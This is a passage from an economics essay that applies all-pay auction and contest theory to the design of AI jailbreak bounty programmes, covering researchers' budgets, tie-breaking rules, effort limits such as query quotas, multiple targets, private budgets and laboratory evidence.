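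Smaller units bring the result closer to the last section's solution. If A and B can spend any multiple of $100, A's most common effort is 10.1 and A's expected payoff is 29.9. Average total effort falls from 10.5 with units of $1,000 to about 9.7, compared with 9.6 when effort is perfectly divisible and the richer researcher wins ties. There can be several equilibria when effort comes in units, but Cohen and colleagues prove that as the unit shrinks, the payoffs in all of them approach the same values, which here are 30 for A and zero for B.

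The third repair is to let B spend any amount below 10 but not 10 itself. A's effort of exactly 10 then wins for certain, whatever the tie rule. Pastine and Pastine prove that an equilibrium exists in a broad class of contests of this kind, including ones with many contestants and several identical prizes. Leaving aside some technical conditions, their theorem requires the following of every contestant whose budget might hold them back:

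- They can get as close as they like to their limit but cannot reach it.
- No two of them have the same limit.
- Just below the limit, more effort makes a win less profitable.
- A loser who has spent almost the limit bears at least part of the cost.

They also require a clear dividing line between the contestants strong enough to be sure of a prize and the rest. In a contest for one prize, one contestant must be able to outspend all the others and still profit from winning. A with 20 and B with less than 10 meet these conditions.

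Standard existence theorems do not cover contests with budgets. Many of them assume that players can choose the highest effort in their range and can protect their payoff by going slightly higher if a rival does. A researcher at the top of a binding budget can't go higher. Pastine and Pastine first add the missing limit to each contestant's possible efforts. Simon and Zame's work then guarantees that some tie rule produces an equilibrium. Pastine and Pastine show that in at least one such equilibrium nobody has a mass point at their own limit, so removing the limits preserves the equilibrium. Finally, they show that it remains an equilibrium under any tie rule.

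They consider the choice between "at most" and "less than" arbitrary when effort is money, since a limit of at most $10,000 is the same as one of less than $10,000.01. This is convenient when budgets are unequal, but the wording matters when they are equal. Suppose A and B can both spend any amount below 14. Whatever the other's strategy, each can come arbitrarily close to a certain win by spending close enough to 14, for a payoff close to 26 for A or 16 for B. In equilibrium they would therefore have to expect at least 42 between them, but the prize is worth at most 40 to either, so no equilibrium exists. If both can spend exactly 14, there is an equilibrium in which both do. Pastine and Pastine's conditions exclude equal budgets like these.

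The tie-breaking rule also matters in Hart's solution for unequal limits. According to Szech, Hart keeps the coin toss, and the result is similar to giving both researchers the smaller limit and awarding every tie to the one with the larger limit. In our example, A would spend just over 10 under the coin toss and exactly 10 under the alternative. When effort is perfectly divisible, only the alternative has an exact equilibrium, so we should read the coin-toss solution as an outcome that A can approach but not reach.

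### What this means for a programme

If there is no equilibrium in definite efforts, an organiser should plan for a range of outcomes. With equal budgets of 14, the model predicts a total effort of 28 every time. With budgets of 20 the average is 26.25, but individual contests vary widely:

| Total effort of A and B | Share of contests |
|---|---|
| Less than 20 | 1/6 |
| 20 to 30 | 1/2 |
| 40 | 1/3 |

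If the number of reports rises with effort, an organiser who hires enough reviewers for the average contest will have too few in about 46% of contests. One quiet contest also does not mean the prize was too small, since the same prize and researchers produce both quiet and busy contests. Effort does not vary in this way in the lottery contest, where A and B each choose a fixed effort.

The absence of any equilibrium is much less serious. Suppose B has no budget and a coin toss settles ties. A can win with any positive effort, but there is no smallest positive effort, so there is no equilibrium. Still, A will obviously make a token effort and win the prize. The model has no exact answer only because effort is infinitely divisible and B has an even chance of winning if neither makes any effort.

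The contest with budgets of 20 and 10 is similar. Suppose A spends $10,000.01 whenever the last section's solution has A spend $10,000, and nothing else changes. B cannot gain by deviating, even if a coin toss decides ties. A could save a cent by going back to $10,000, since B almost never spends exactly that amount, but no other change would gain A more than a cent. Economists call this an approximate equilibrium, because nobody can gain more than a negligible amount by changing their strategy. Average total effort is still 9.6, and A still wins about 96% of the time.

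A real programme is unlikely to meet the conditions for non-existence. Researchers spend whole cents and send whole queries, so they choose from a finite number of effort levels. Many programmes also settle ties by time rather than by a coin toss, as Gray Swan did on its leaderboards. If an analyst reports that a proposed programme has no equilibrium, the organiser should first check how the model treats ties and whether it allows arbitrarily small changes in effort. The organiser does not need to cancel the programme or raise the prize.

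The tie rule matters more when budgets are equal. With budgets of 20 and 10, A can avoid a tie by spending an extra cent. With equal budgets of 20, A and B tie in a third of contests, and with equal budgets of 14 they always tie. The rule therefore often determines who gets the money, and it affects how much each is willing to spend.

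## Allowing for more researchers, several targets and private budgets

So far, we have assumed that two researchers who know each other's budgets compete for a single prize. Real programmes may attract dozens of people, offer prizes on several models, and tell entrants little about one another. We can relax these assumptions one at a time to see which earlier results still hold.

### A third researcher and beyond

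Suppose C joins A and B. C values winning at 28 rather than 30, because C thinks there is a one-in-fifteen chance that the organiser will refuse to pay. If nobody's budget matters, C stays out. Che and Gale note that when valuations all differ, only the two contestants with the highest valuations make any effort. An effort of 15 would beat A half the time and B 62.5% of the time, so C would beat both 31% of the time. That chance is worth 8.75 to C, less than the 15 C would spend. Any other positive effort would also lose money, so total effort stays at 26.25.

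Baye and colleagues show that if more than two contestants value the prize equally, there are infinitely many equilibria. If A, B and C all valued winning at 30, each might spend 10 on average, or one might stay out while the other two averaged 15. In all of these equilibria, total effort averages 30 and nobody expects to profit. If A values winning at 40 and B and C both value it at 30, average total effort is 26.25 when C stays out. It falls to 25.6 when B and C behave alike, each staying out half the time, so an extra researcher can slightly reduce total effort.

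Small equal budgets give C a reason to join. If k researchers each spend their whole budget m, each wins with probability 1/k, so a researcher who values winning at v gains v/k − m on average. When all three spend budgets of 9, A gains 4.3 on average, B gains 1 and C gains 0.3. Total effort is 27, compared with 18 without C.

C's decision depends on a narrow margin. With budgets of 9.5, C would lose 0.2 on average in a three-way tie and would stay out, so total effort would be only 19. C might stay out even when C could expect a small gain, as many weak players did in the experiment by Llorente-Saguer and colleagues.

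The same calculation works with more researchers. Suppose ten researchers value winning at 30 and each has a budget of 4. There is an equilibrium in which seven spend their whole budget and three stay out. Each of the seven expects to gain about 0.3, but if an eighth joined, each would expect to lose 0.25. Total effort is 28. The theory does not determine which seven take part, and strangers who cannot coordinate may easily end up with five or nine participants.

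Researchers with equal, small budgets therefore still spend all they have, but the limit on those budgets falls from half the lower valuation with two researchers to a third of the lowest valuation with three.

Unequal budgets are as damaging with many researchers as with two. Suppose one of the ten has a budget of 5 instead of 4. That researcher can win for certain by spending slightly more than 4, so their average profit must be at least 26. The others won't accept an average loss, and the prize is worth 30 to whoever wins it. Total effort therefore can't exceed 4, however many researchers with budgets of 4 take part.

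### Calculating profits without solving the contest

Finding everyone's strategy is hard with three or more unequal researchers, but the payoff rule of Pastine and Pastine extends to any number of contestants and identical prizes. A researcher's reach is the smaller of their budget and their valuation of the prize. With one prize, the threshold is the second-longest reach. The researcher with the longest reach has an expected payoff equal to their valuation minus the threshold, which Pastine and Pastine call the researcher's power, and everyone else's expected payoff is zero.

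For example, suppose A and C have budgets of 40 and B has a budget of only 10.

| Researcher | Valuation | Budget | Reach | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 28 | 40 | 28 | 0 |

The threshold is C's reach of 28, so A expects 40 − 28 = 12. Without C, the threshold would be 10 and A would expect 30.

These profits also limit total effort, which on average equals the prize's value to the winner minus everyone's profits. The prize is worth between 28 and 40, so total effort averages between 16 and 28. It averages 23.8 if B stays out, compared with 9.6 when A faces B alone. Adding one researcher with a long reach can therefore more than double total effort, while adding any number of researchers with budgets of 10 would leave it at 10 or less.

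If there are two identical prizes and each researcher can win only one, the threshold is the third-longest reach, B's 10. A then expects 30 and C expects 18. The two prizes are worth at most 70 to their winners, so total effort is at most 22 after subtracting these expected payoffs. This is less than with one prize because A and C no longer need to beat each other.

The payoff formula does not show who takes part. A, B and C need not all be active when B's budget is below C's valuation, as it is here. Pastine and Pastine argue that they must be, but their algebra contains a slip. If B stays out, A and C behave as they would in a two-person contest. B could then spend almost 10 and beat both 20% of the time, but that chance of winning is worth only 5.9. B would lose money with any effort up to 25.3, so there is an equilibrium without B. If B's budget were 27, however, B could gain about 1.2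 by joining, and would have to be active in any equilibrium.

Cohen and colleagues prove a related result for effort in small units. If every budget is below its owner's valuation and one contestant has the largest budget, only that contestant earns more than a negligible profit, regardless of who values winning most. As in the argument about the crowd, the richest contestant can guarantee a profit, so even the smallest effort they make must win reasonably often. Everyone else sometimes makes a smaller effort that is certain to lose, and in equilibrium their other efforts can't earn more than that one.

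The others may still compete. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, three contestants value winning at 10, 8 and 7 but have budgets of 3, 4 and 5, so those who value the prize more have less to spend. The first takes part 40% of the time and the second 29%. The third always takes part and is the only one who expects a profit.

These results fail when two researchers are tied for the largest budget. Cohen and colleagues consider one contestant who values winning at 100 but can spend only 3, and two who value it at 6 and can spend 4. In one equilibrium, the first contestant always spends 1 and expects a profit of 10.1, because both rivals stay out in one contest out of nine. In another, one of the richer two never takes part, and the other usually spends 4 and expects a profit of 2. Pastine and Pastine's formula doesn't apply when two researchers' reaches are tied at the threshold, because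 contests outside its conditions can have several equilibria with different profits, as shown in a proof they cite by Klose and Kovenock.

A larger budget still beats a higher valuation when there are many researchers, provided one of them clearly has the longest reach. The warning about unequal budgets needs qualifying, because a rich researcher discourages the others only if none of them has a comparable reach.

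### Two targets

Gray Swan and OpenAI have both offered several prizes at once, so a researcher may have to divide a budget among them. Liu and colleagues analyse this problem for two researchers. Their simplest result, Theorem 2, applies when the researchers have the same budget and value both targets equally.

Suppose A no longer gains any reputation, so A and B both value each target at 30, and each has a budget of 20. In equilibrium, each spends an amount chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 20 on the first target and the rest of its budget on the second, so total effort is always 40.

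To check this, suppose B behaves this way. If A puts effort x into either target, A beats B there with probability x/20, which is worth 30 × x/20 = 1.5x to A. Each unit of effort brings in 1.5 on either target, so A should spend the whole 20 and is indifferent about how to divide it. A and B each have an expected profit of 30 − 20 = 10.

The split has to be unpredictable. If A always spent 10 on each target, B could spend 10.1 on one of them and nothing on the other, for a guaranteed profit of 19.9.

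The next table compares total effort with one and two targets.

| Prizes | Budgets of 10 each | Budgets of 20 each | Budgets of 60 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Two of 15 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Two of 30 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

With budgets of 20, a second prize of 30 doubles the organiser's spending but raises total effort by only a third, because A and B run out of budget. With budgets of 10, the organiser pays 60 instead of 30 for the same 20 units of effort, now spread over two targets. Splitting the original prize in two leaves both spending and total effort unchanged.

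A second target makes total effort more predictable. With one target and budgets of 20, each researcher randomises between a small effort and the full 20. With two targets worth 30 each, both researchers always spend their full budgets. The effort on each target still varies a great deal. In a quarter of contests, one target receives less than 10 in total and the other more than 30. An organiser who needs both targets tested thoroughly cannot rely on equal prizes to divide effort equally.

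An organiser also can't predict behaviour by analysing each target separately. With budgets of 10 and a single target worth 30, A and B would both spend exactly 10 on it. With two such targets, each one's effort on either target is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, because effort on one target now leaves less for the other.

Unequal budgets reduce total effort less with two targets than with one. Suppose A has 20 and B has 10, and A wins any tie at 10. In one equilibrium, A competes for each target as it would in the one-target contest. B tries for the first target a third of the time, tries for the second a third of the time, and otherwise stays out. A's effort averages 16.7 and B's 3.3, for a total of 20, the same as when both have 10. With one target, raising A's budget from 10 to 20 halves total effort. With two, A uses the extra budget because it has two targets to defend.

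This case is easy because A can afford to spend 10 on each target. Liu and colleagues state their general solution for any two unequal budgets, but when the budgets are close, some of the strategies cost more than the richer researcher has. If B has 20, for example, A must sometimes spend 20 on one target and up to 10 on the other. That can total 30, so the solution doesn't work if A has only 21. Nearly equal budgets need a different solution.

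### More targets, and prizes drawn by lottery

For three targets, Liu and colleagues solve only cases in which both researchers agree on what each target is worth. Each researcher's budget must also be at least half the targets' combined value and at least the value of the most valuable target. If each target is worth 30, each budget must be at least 45. Both researchers then spend exactly 45 every time, so total effort equals the prize money and neither profits.

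When Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025, it was still not known whether an equilibrium always exists for more than three targets. The difficulty comes from differences in the targets' values and the researchers' budgets. The problem is much simpler when the values are equal and the budgets are equal. With four targets worth 30 each and budgets of 20 each, A and B can treat the targets as two pairs, set aside 10 for each pair, and randomise the split within it. Total effort is still 40, although the prize money has risen to 120.

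A lottery rule removes much of this complexity. *Equilibria of Chinese Auctions* (Brânzei, Forero and colleagues, 2012) studies charity raffles in which each item has its own basket and people divide their tickets among the baskets, so each basket is in effect a separate lottery contest.

If tickets cost money and n people value an item equally at v, each spends v(n − 1)/n² on it in equilibrium. With two targets each worth 30, A and B each spend 7.5 on each target, for a total effort of 30. The second prize therefore doubles total effort, as long as each budget is at least 15. Nobody needs to randomise in this equilibrium, and Adamo and Matros (2009), who study contests for several prizes with private budgets, cite earlier findings of pure-strategy equilibria in such lottery versions.

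Brânzei and colleagues also consider free tickets that have no other use, such as a query quota from an organiser. If everyone agrees on what the items are worth, there is an equilibrium in which each person divides their tickets in proportion to those values, even if some people have more tickets than others. With targets worth 30 and 15, a researcher with 300 free queries would use 200 on the first and 100 on the second, and one with 600 would use 400 and 200.

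There are two exceptions. The first arises when effort comes in large units. Suppose A has three weeks and B has one, they can only work in whole weeks, and there are two equal targets. If A gives two weeks to the first target, B prefers the second, but then A would rather give two weeks to the second, so they never settle on a fixed plan.

The second exception arises when only one person wants an item. As before, that person has no smallest effort to settle on. Brânzei and colleagues show that the organiser can restore an equilibrium by adding a ticket of its own to each basket and keeping the item if that ticket wins. In a jailbreak contest, the chance that nobody succeeds can have the same effect. If that chance is equivalent to an organiser's ticket of 5, B would spend 7.2 on a target worth 30 that nobody else wanted, and would succeed 59% of the time.

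### When budgets are private

The sharpest results for two researchers depend on each knowing the other's budget. A can push B out with a tiny advantage only if both know that A has it. In *On the Continuous Equilibria of Affiliated-Value, All-Pay Auctions with Private Budget Constraints*, Kotowski and Li (2013) suppose instead that each contestant knows only their own budget and has private information about what winning is worth, though everyone knows how budgets and valuations are distributed.

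They look for an equilibrium in which each researcher plans an effort that rises smoothly with their valuation, then spends the smaller of that amount and their whole budget. Nobody randomises, but rivals still can't predict a researcher's effort because they don't know that researcher's valuation or budget.

Kotowski and Li prove that such an equilibrium exists under three main conditions:

- Budgets are independent of each other and of valuations, and are spread out smoothly, with no single amount that many people share.
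- Researchers' information about the value of winning may be correlated, but not too strongly.
- Budgets are not too concentrated at any level of effort. Otherwise, a slightly higher effort would beat so many researchers who had run out of budget that it would more than pay for itself, and planned effort would have to jump.

For two researchers whose valuations are independent, planned effort b at valuation v rises at the rate

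b′(v) = v·h(v)·(1 − G(b)) / (1 − v·g(b)·(1 − H(v))).

Here H(v) is the probability that a rival's valuation is below v, and G(b) is the probability that a rival's budget is below b. The densities h and g are the rates at which those probabilities rise. Without budget limits, the formula reduces to v·h(v).

Suppose valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 40, and budgets anywhere between 5 and 45. The formula then gives these planned efforts:

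| Valuation | Planned effort without budget limits | Planned effort with private budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| 30 | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 19.4 |

Researchers who value winning moderately and have ample budgets work harder when budgets may constrain their rivals. For example, a researcher who values winning at 20 and plans to spend 5 could spend one more unit of effort. That would beat rivals who planned to spend slightly more than 5, as it would without budget limits. It would also beat rivals who would have spent more but have budgets between 5 and 6. One rival in 40 has such a budget, and half of those value winning at more than 20, so beating them adds 1.25 percentage points to the chance of winning. That is worth 0.25, which offsets a quarter of the extra unit of effort.

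Someone who values winning at 40 gains little in this way, because no rival values it more. They can also spend slightly less, because some rivals who would otherwise come close can't spend enough.

On average, these budgets hardly affect total effort, which falls from 13.3 to about 13. When A is known to have 20 and B to have 10, B usually gives up, but when neither knows the other's budget, a researcher with 10 still has a reasonable chance and keeps trying. Revealing entrants' resources, whether by publishing them or through a leaderboard, may therefore discourage people who would otherwise have competed.

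Private budgets also make winning less discouraging when researchers are unsure what the prize is worth. If B wins, A may have held back because A knew something bad about the prize, such as the organiser's record of refusing to pay. Kotowski and Li point out that when budgets may bind, B could also have won because A ran out of money, which gives B another reason to make more effort.

However, an equilibrium of this smooth kind can disappear when there are more researchers. In one of Kotowski and Li's examples, scaled to the amounts used here, valuations run from 0 to 40 and budgets are at least 4 and average 14. A smooth equilibrium exists with two researchers, but not with three or ten. Equilibria in which planned effort jumps may still exist.

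Clustered budgets produce such jumps even with two researchers. In another example on the same scale, half of all researchers have a budget of 8 and half have 40, and the prize is worth the average of the two researchers' private estimates. A researcher with a budget of 40 plans to spend at most 1.4 if their estimate is below 10.6, and at least 8 if it is above. The jump is worthwhile because it beats any rival with a budget of 8. A shared query quota that limits many entrants but not all could have the same effect.

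The least realistic condition for AI contests is that budgets and valuations are independent. Cheap AI agents raise a researcher's budget and effective valuation together, so entrants with large budgets will tend to have high valuations too. Kotowski and Li's results do not cover that case, so an organiser should be wary of assuming that private budgets always leave total effort almost unchanged.

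## Setting effort limits and rules for ties

An organiser cannot choose how much time or money researchers have, but it can limit how much they use and decide whom to pay when two of them tie. In the all-pay auction, the best combination of these rules raises the total effort of A and B from 26.25 to 34.3 without increasing the prize. A badly chosen limit lowers total effort. Participants in laboratory experiments have also responded much less strongly than the theory predicts.

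### What limits and ties look like in a programme

An effort limit can be a testing window, a query quota or an equal allowance of computing. Suppose the organiser wants nobody to spend more than 14 ($14,000). If an hour of work costs $100, that is 140 hours. A researcher who sends 40 queries an hour would send 5,600 in that time, so the organiser could set a quota of 5,600 queries. If researchers can spare 20 hours a week, a seven-week testing window would set the same limit.

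A short window mainly restrains people who work by hand, while a quota mainly restrains AI agents. A quota also applies only to the organiser's own system, so researchers can still prepare elsewhere. Giving entrants equal computing allowances limits effort only if the rules also forbid them to use their own computing. The allowance also changes who pays, because researchers lose nothing by spending credits they can't use for anything else.

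Two researchers tie when they report the same flaw, get the same score or submit reports that the judges cannot rank. Researchers who hit the same limit often tie, so an organiser who sets a limit should also choose a tie rule.

### How a limit can raise total effort

Che and Gale warned that laws limiting political spending might increase it. An organiser who wants more testing would welcome that effect. A limit that both researchers can reach works like equal budgets. If a coin toss settles ties, a limit between 13.1 and 15 raises the total effort of A and B above 26.25, because A can no longer exceed the effort B can make, and B no longer stays out.

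Limits below 13.1 reduce average total effort, and limits between 15 and 30 leave it unchanged. An organiser who is unsure of the valuations should therefore err on the high side. If B turns out to value winning at only 27, a limit of 14 is slightly too high to encourage B, and total effort averages 22.6, the same as with no limit.

A limit can raise total effort much more when budgets are unequal. If A has 20 to spend and B has 10, B usually stays out and total effort averages 9.6. A limit of 10 removes A's advantage, so both spend 10 and total effort more than doubles. A limit of 11 would be useless because A could still spend more than B's entire budget.

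The gain is even larger in the earlier example of ten researchers, nine with budgets of 4 and one with 5. Limiting everyone to 4 could raise total effort from at most 4 to 28. Like the other sharp results about equal budgets, this depends on no researcher getting slightly more than the others out of the same quota. Even so, it is probably the best reason to consider a limit when one entrant has far more computing than the rest.

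A limit of 15 also cuts A's expected profit from 10 to 5. Che and Gale add that a limit makes the prize go less often to whoever values it most. An organiser may not mind who wins, but A may prefer to work on another programme.

Effort limits bring none of these gains when extra effort only improves the odds of winning. In the lottery contest, A spends 9.8 and B spends 7.3, so a limit of 15 changes nothing. A limit of 8 cuts total effort from 17.1 to 15.5. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues cite a 2002 proof by Fang that a limit does not increase total effort in lottery contests. Luck matters a great deal in a race to find a single jailbreak, so the organiser has little reason to impose a limit except to control its own costs.

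### Choosing who wins a tie

Szech treats the tie rule as a second tool and gives the example of weightlifting, where at the time the lighter athlete won if two lifted the same weight. In the contest between A and B, B is the weaker researcher because winning is worth less to B.

Suppose both spend the limit m, and A wins a fraction α of ties. A expects to gain 40α − m and B expects 30(1 − α) − m. With a coin toss, B breaks even at a limit of 15 while A still gains 5. If B wins more of the ties, B will accept a higher limit, and A will accept it too as long as A doesn't expect a loss. The highest limit both will accept is 17.1, where both break even. This requires 40α = 30(1 − α), so α = 3/7. Szech proves that no other combination of a shared limit and a tie rule produces a higher average total.

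Odds of three in seven are awkward to explain to entrants. Among rules that use a coin toss or always favour the same researcher, the best is to give B every tie and set the limit at 30, B's valuation. B can now win for certain by spending 30, because A can no longer go slightly higher. In the quarter of contests in which B would have stayed out, B spends 30 instead, and A's behaviour does not change.

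| Limit and tie rule | A's average effort | B's average effort | Total effort | A's chance of winning | Average of the higher effort | Is effort predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 15 | 11.25 | 26.25 | 62.5% | 18.75 | No |
| 10, coin toss | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 10 | Yes |
| 15, coin toss | 15 | 15 | 30 | 50% | 15 | Yes |
| 30, B wins ties | 15 | 18.75 | 33.75 | 37.5% | 22.5 | No |
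| 17.1, A wins 3/7 of ties | 17.1 | 17.1 | 34.3 | 43% | 17.1 | Yes |

Effort is predictable when both researchers at least break even by always spending the limit. They do so at a limit of 15 with a coin toss and at 17.1 with the 3/7 rule, and neither can spend more to break the tie. Without a limit, either could always break it. With a limit of 30 and every tie going to B, A would lose all 30 if both spent the limit. A therefore cannot settle on 30, and B could slightly outspend any lower amount A settled on, so they keep randomising.

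Two of these totals are the highest of several possible outcomes. A limit of 15 with a coin toss can produce less than 30, as can equal budgets of exactly 15. A limit of exactly 30 with ties going to B can produce anything from 26.25 to 33.75. Szech shows that a slightly lower limit removes the ambiguity. A limit of 14.9 gives 29.8 with a coin toss, and a limit of 29.9 gives 33.6 with ties going to B.

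Setting the limit slightly too high also reduces total effort less under the 3/7 rule than under a coin toss. With a coin toss, raising the limit from 15 to 16 lowers total effort from 30 to 26.25. With the 3/7 rule, raising it from 17.1 to 18 lowers total effort only to 33.7, because B still spends the full amount 93% of the time.

These gains all arise because A values winning more than B does. If A also valued winning at 30, total effort would average 30 with no limit, and no limit or tie rule could raise it. If A valued winning at 60, the average total would be 22.5 with no limit, 30 with a limit of 15 and ties decided by a coin toss, 37.5 with a limit of 30 and ties going to B, and 40 with the best limit and tie odds for that case. As A's valuation grows without bound, these four totals approach 15, 30, 45 and 60 respectively.

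### When the organiser favours the wrong researcher

An organiser often cannot tell who is weaker, because it may see past winnings or team size but not what winning is worth to each entrant. A rule that favours newcomers also gives experienced researchers a reason to enter under a new name. Szech's formulas also give the total effort when the organiser favours A by mistake.

| Limit and tie rule | Total effort if the favoured researcher is B | Total effort if it is A |
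|---|---|---|
| 17.1, favoured researcher wins 4/7 of ties | 34.3 | 21.7 |
| 30, favoured researcher wins all ties | 33.75 | 26.25 |
| 15, favoured researcher wins all ties | 15.9 | 14.1 |

The simple rule with a limit of 30 yields only 0.5 less than the optimum. If the judgment about which contestant is weaker is wrong, the total just returns to what it would be without a limit, so the simple rule looks like the better choice for anyone unsure which contestant is weaker.

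A strict limit works badly with a tie rule that always favours the same person. If the limit is 15 and B wins every tie there, B can secure the prize by reaching the limit, and A cannot respond. A then stays out half the time. Gray Swan settled ties on its leaderboards by speed, which may amount to giving them to A if A is usually faster. With a limit of 15, that could reduce total effort to 14.1, compared with 30 under a coin toss. Researchers might also start competing to finish early, which a quota would not limit.

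Splitting the prize can replace a random draw if researchers care only about average gains. A split may do better than a draw if A still gets the full 10 in reputation from a shared win. The organiser could then set a limit of 20 and, after a tie, pay A 10 and B 20. Each would get 20 from the tie and be willing to spend 20, for a total effort of 40.

Judges may also call a tie when two reports are close. *All-Pay Auctions with Ties* (Gelder, Kovenock and Roberson, 2016) analyses contests in which a researcher must lead by a certain margin to win outright, and otherwise both get the same fraction of the prize. Researchers then compete to avoid losing as well as to win, and typically choose their effort at random from several separate ranges. Calling close reports ties therefore does not make effort predictable the way a shared limit can.

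### Limits that researchers can get round

All the gains so far depend on nobody being able to exceed the limit. In a comment on the original lobbying paper, Kaplan and Wettstein (2006) argue that many limits can be exceeded. Baseball teams pay a tax when their salaries go over the cap, and an Israeli party that broke campaign finance rules in 1999 paid a $3.2 million fine after its candidate had won. A researcher with a query quota might get around it by doing more work offline or borrowing a colleague's account.

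They assume that effort above the limit is possible at an extra cost, which is the same for both contestants. A and B then decide how much to spend in total, including the cost of getting round the limit. Whoever spends more still makes more effort and wins, so they still spend 26.25 between them and B still stays out a quarter of the time. But that spending produces less testing. If effort above 10 costs twice as much, the effort that counts towards winning falls to 20.4, and the other 5.8 is spent on evading the limit.

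Making evasion very expensive does not solve this. Suppose A and B can exceed a limit of 14, but the price is so high that they can afford only a tiny amount above it. A can still edge ahead of B, so B still stays out a quarter of the time, and both waste money on tiny leads. The effort that counts averages 18.8, compared with 28 if exceeding 14 were impossible.

Che and Gale replied that a soft limit can still increase spending if it burdens the stronger side more. A quota might do this to an entrant who relies on AI agents. Suppose both researchers value winning at 30, but a unit of effort costs B 1 and A only 0.75, because A's queries are automated. Without a quota, A's effort averages 15 and B's 11.25, as before. Now suppose a quota forces A to do everything beyond an effort of 20 by hand, at a cost of 1 per unit, but doesn't affect B, who sends too few queries to reach it. A's average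 effort stays at 15, but B stays out only a sixth of the time and B's average rises to 13.3. Total effort rises from 26.25 to 28.3.

Penalties are less promising. In their reply, Che and Gale show that a fine for exceeding the limit leaves total costs unchanged, even when A's costs are lower, while a non-monetary penalty, such as exclusion from future contests, raises total costs. But higher costs need not mean more testing. Suppose each unit of effort above 10 brings a risk of exclusion that either researcher would pay 0.25 to avoid. Their total costs rise from 22.5 to 23.5, but their total effort falls from 26.25 to 24.5. An organiser who wants useful work would do better to limit the resource that gives the stronger entrant the advantage than to penalise everyone who exceeds a general limit.

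### Large fields and attackers without limits

The encouraging results are for contests with two or a handful of researchers. In *Bid Caps in Contests*, Olszewski and Siegel (2016) study contests with many entrants and many prizes. They prove that when the cost of effort is proportional to effort, any limit that restrains at least one entrant lowers total effort in every sufficiently large contest.

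For example, 100 researchers compete for 50 equal prizes, and the value they place on winning is spread evenly from 0 to 40. Without a limit, the 50 who value winning most spend about 20 each, just enough to deter the researcher with the next-highest valuation, for a total of 1,000. With a limit of 15, about 57 take part and spend 15 each, for a total of about 857. The extra entrants add less effort than the limit removes from the other 50.

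This is because the least keen participant has to break even. With 50 prizes, total effort therefore equals 50 times that person's valuation, with or without a limit. A limit attracts people who value winning less, so the lowest valuation among participants falls from 20 to about 17, and total effort falls with it. In a large field, lowering the limit slightly brings in only a few more people, but in a contest between two people, one person's decision can change the outcome abruptly, as when lowering the limit from just above 15 to 15 stops B from staying out.

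Olszewski and Siegel find that a limit can still help if each extra hour burdens a researcher more than the last. In the example with 100 researchers, the burden would have to rise faster than the square of effort. They also show that soft limits never help in large contests. Gray Swan's leaderboards fit the all-pay auction best. Each had dozens of prizes, so a limit would probably have reduced total effort unless it removed a large gap in resources.

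Maximising total effort may also be the wrong goal. Criminals who attack a deployed model face no effort limit, so a programme that limits its testers may miss jailbreaks that a more persistent attacker would find. Without a limit, at least one of A and B puts in more than 20 units of effort in half of contests, but neither ever does under a limit of 15 or 17.1. Under either limit, testers would miss a jailbreak that takes 20 units to find, even though total effort is higher.

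By this standard, the limit of 30 with ties going to B is the best of the four main options. At least one researcher spends more than 20 in two thirds of contests, and the higher of the two efforts averages 22.5 instead of 18.75. Szech reports that this rule gives the highest average winning effort of any combination of limit and tie rule.

### What happened in the laboratory

The Bonn experiment by Llorente-Saguer and colleagues tested tie rules as well as limits. Three groups broke ties with a coin toss. Two others had a limit of 53 and a tie rule that favoured the weak player, who valued the prize a third as much as the strong player did. The strong player won a sixth of ties in one of these groups, which is close to the theoretical optimum, and none in the other. Each group had 48 participants, who played 40 rounds against changing opponents and swapped roles halfway through.

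The table gives average spending after some practice, for the three groups with a limit of 53.

| Ties won by the strong player | Strong player, predicted and actual | Weak player, predicted and actual | Total, predicted and actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 30 and 35.2 | 10 and 17.5 | 40 and 52.8 |
| One in six | 33.3 and 25.7 | 47.0 and 26.1 | 80.3 and 51.9 |
| None | 23.4 and 27.0 | 45.2 and 31.2 | 68.6 and 58.2 |

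Favouring weak players encouraged them, but it also discouraged strong players more than predicted. The supposedly optimal rule was predicted to double total spending compared with having no effective limit, but it raised spending only from 45.7 to 51.9, which was not a statistically significant difference. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues had worried that participants would find odds of one in six hard to understand.

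Total spending was higher, at 58.2, when the weak player won every tie. This was 27% more than with no effective limit (p = 0.006). The paper's conclusion calls the gains from mild limits insignificant, but its pairwise tests show that this one was significant. But the evidence that the tie rule caused the gain is weak. The same limit with ties decided by a coin toss, which in theory should have no effect, produced spending of 52.8, and the difference between the two rules could easily be chance (p = 0.305). Over all 40 rounds, spending under the two rules was almost equal, at 59.4 and 59.1. Each rule had only six independent observations because participants within a group influenced one another.

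Many participants dropped out when they should have competed. Even strong players often spent nothing, although a small amount would have earned them more. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues show that a dislike of losses cannot fully explain this, because it could not produce an equilibrium in which both players choose zero. They suggest that people think only a few steps ahead. When the weak player wins ties, a weak player who expects the opponent to choose at random will spend the full 53. A strong player who foresees this, but thinks no further, will conclude that winning is impossible and spend nothing.

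Participants also randomised poorly. Their spending in each round depended on their own spending in the previous round, and often on their opponent's. The organiser of a monthly contest might therefore see several busy or quiet months in a row, whereas the theory predicts that effort in one month doesn't depend on effort in earlier months.

The other common finding from experiments on all-pay auctions is that participants' combined spending often exceeds the value of the prize, especially in early rounds. Their choices also tend to cluster at very low and very high amounts. This weakens the case for a strict limit. Encouraging people to spend more achieves less if they already spend more than the theory predicts, and a limit prevents the most eager from overspending. When everyone spends exactly the limit in equilibrium, mistakes can only reduce the total, because no one can spend more than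 the limit.

An earlier experiment shows how much the tie rule can complicate the evidence. In *Mixed strategies and iterative elimination of strongly dominated strategies*, Rapoport and Amaldoss (2000) had pairs of people repeatedly invest capital they could not recover. The larger investment won a fixed reward, and a tie counted as a loss for both. Some pairs had equal capital, which acted as a shared limit, and others had unequal capital. Rapoport and Amaldoss compared the behaviour of equal pairs with an equilibrium in which both people randomise in the same way.

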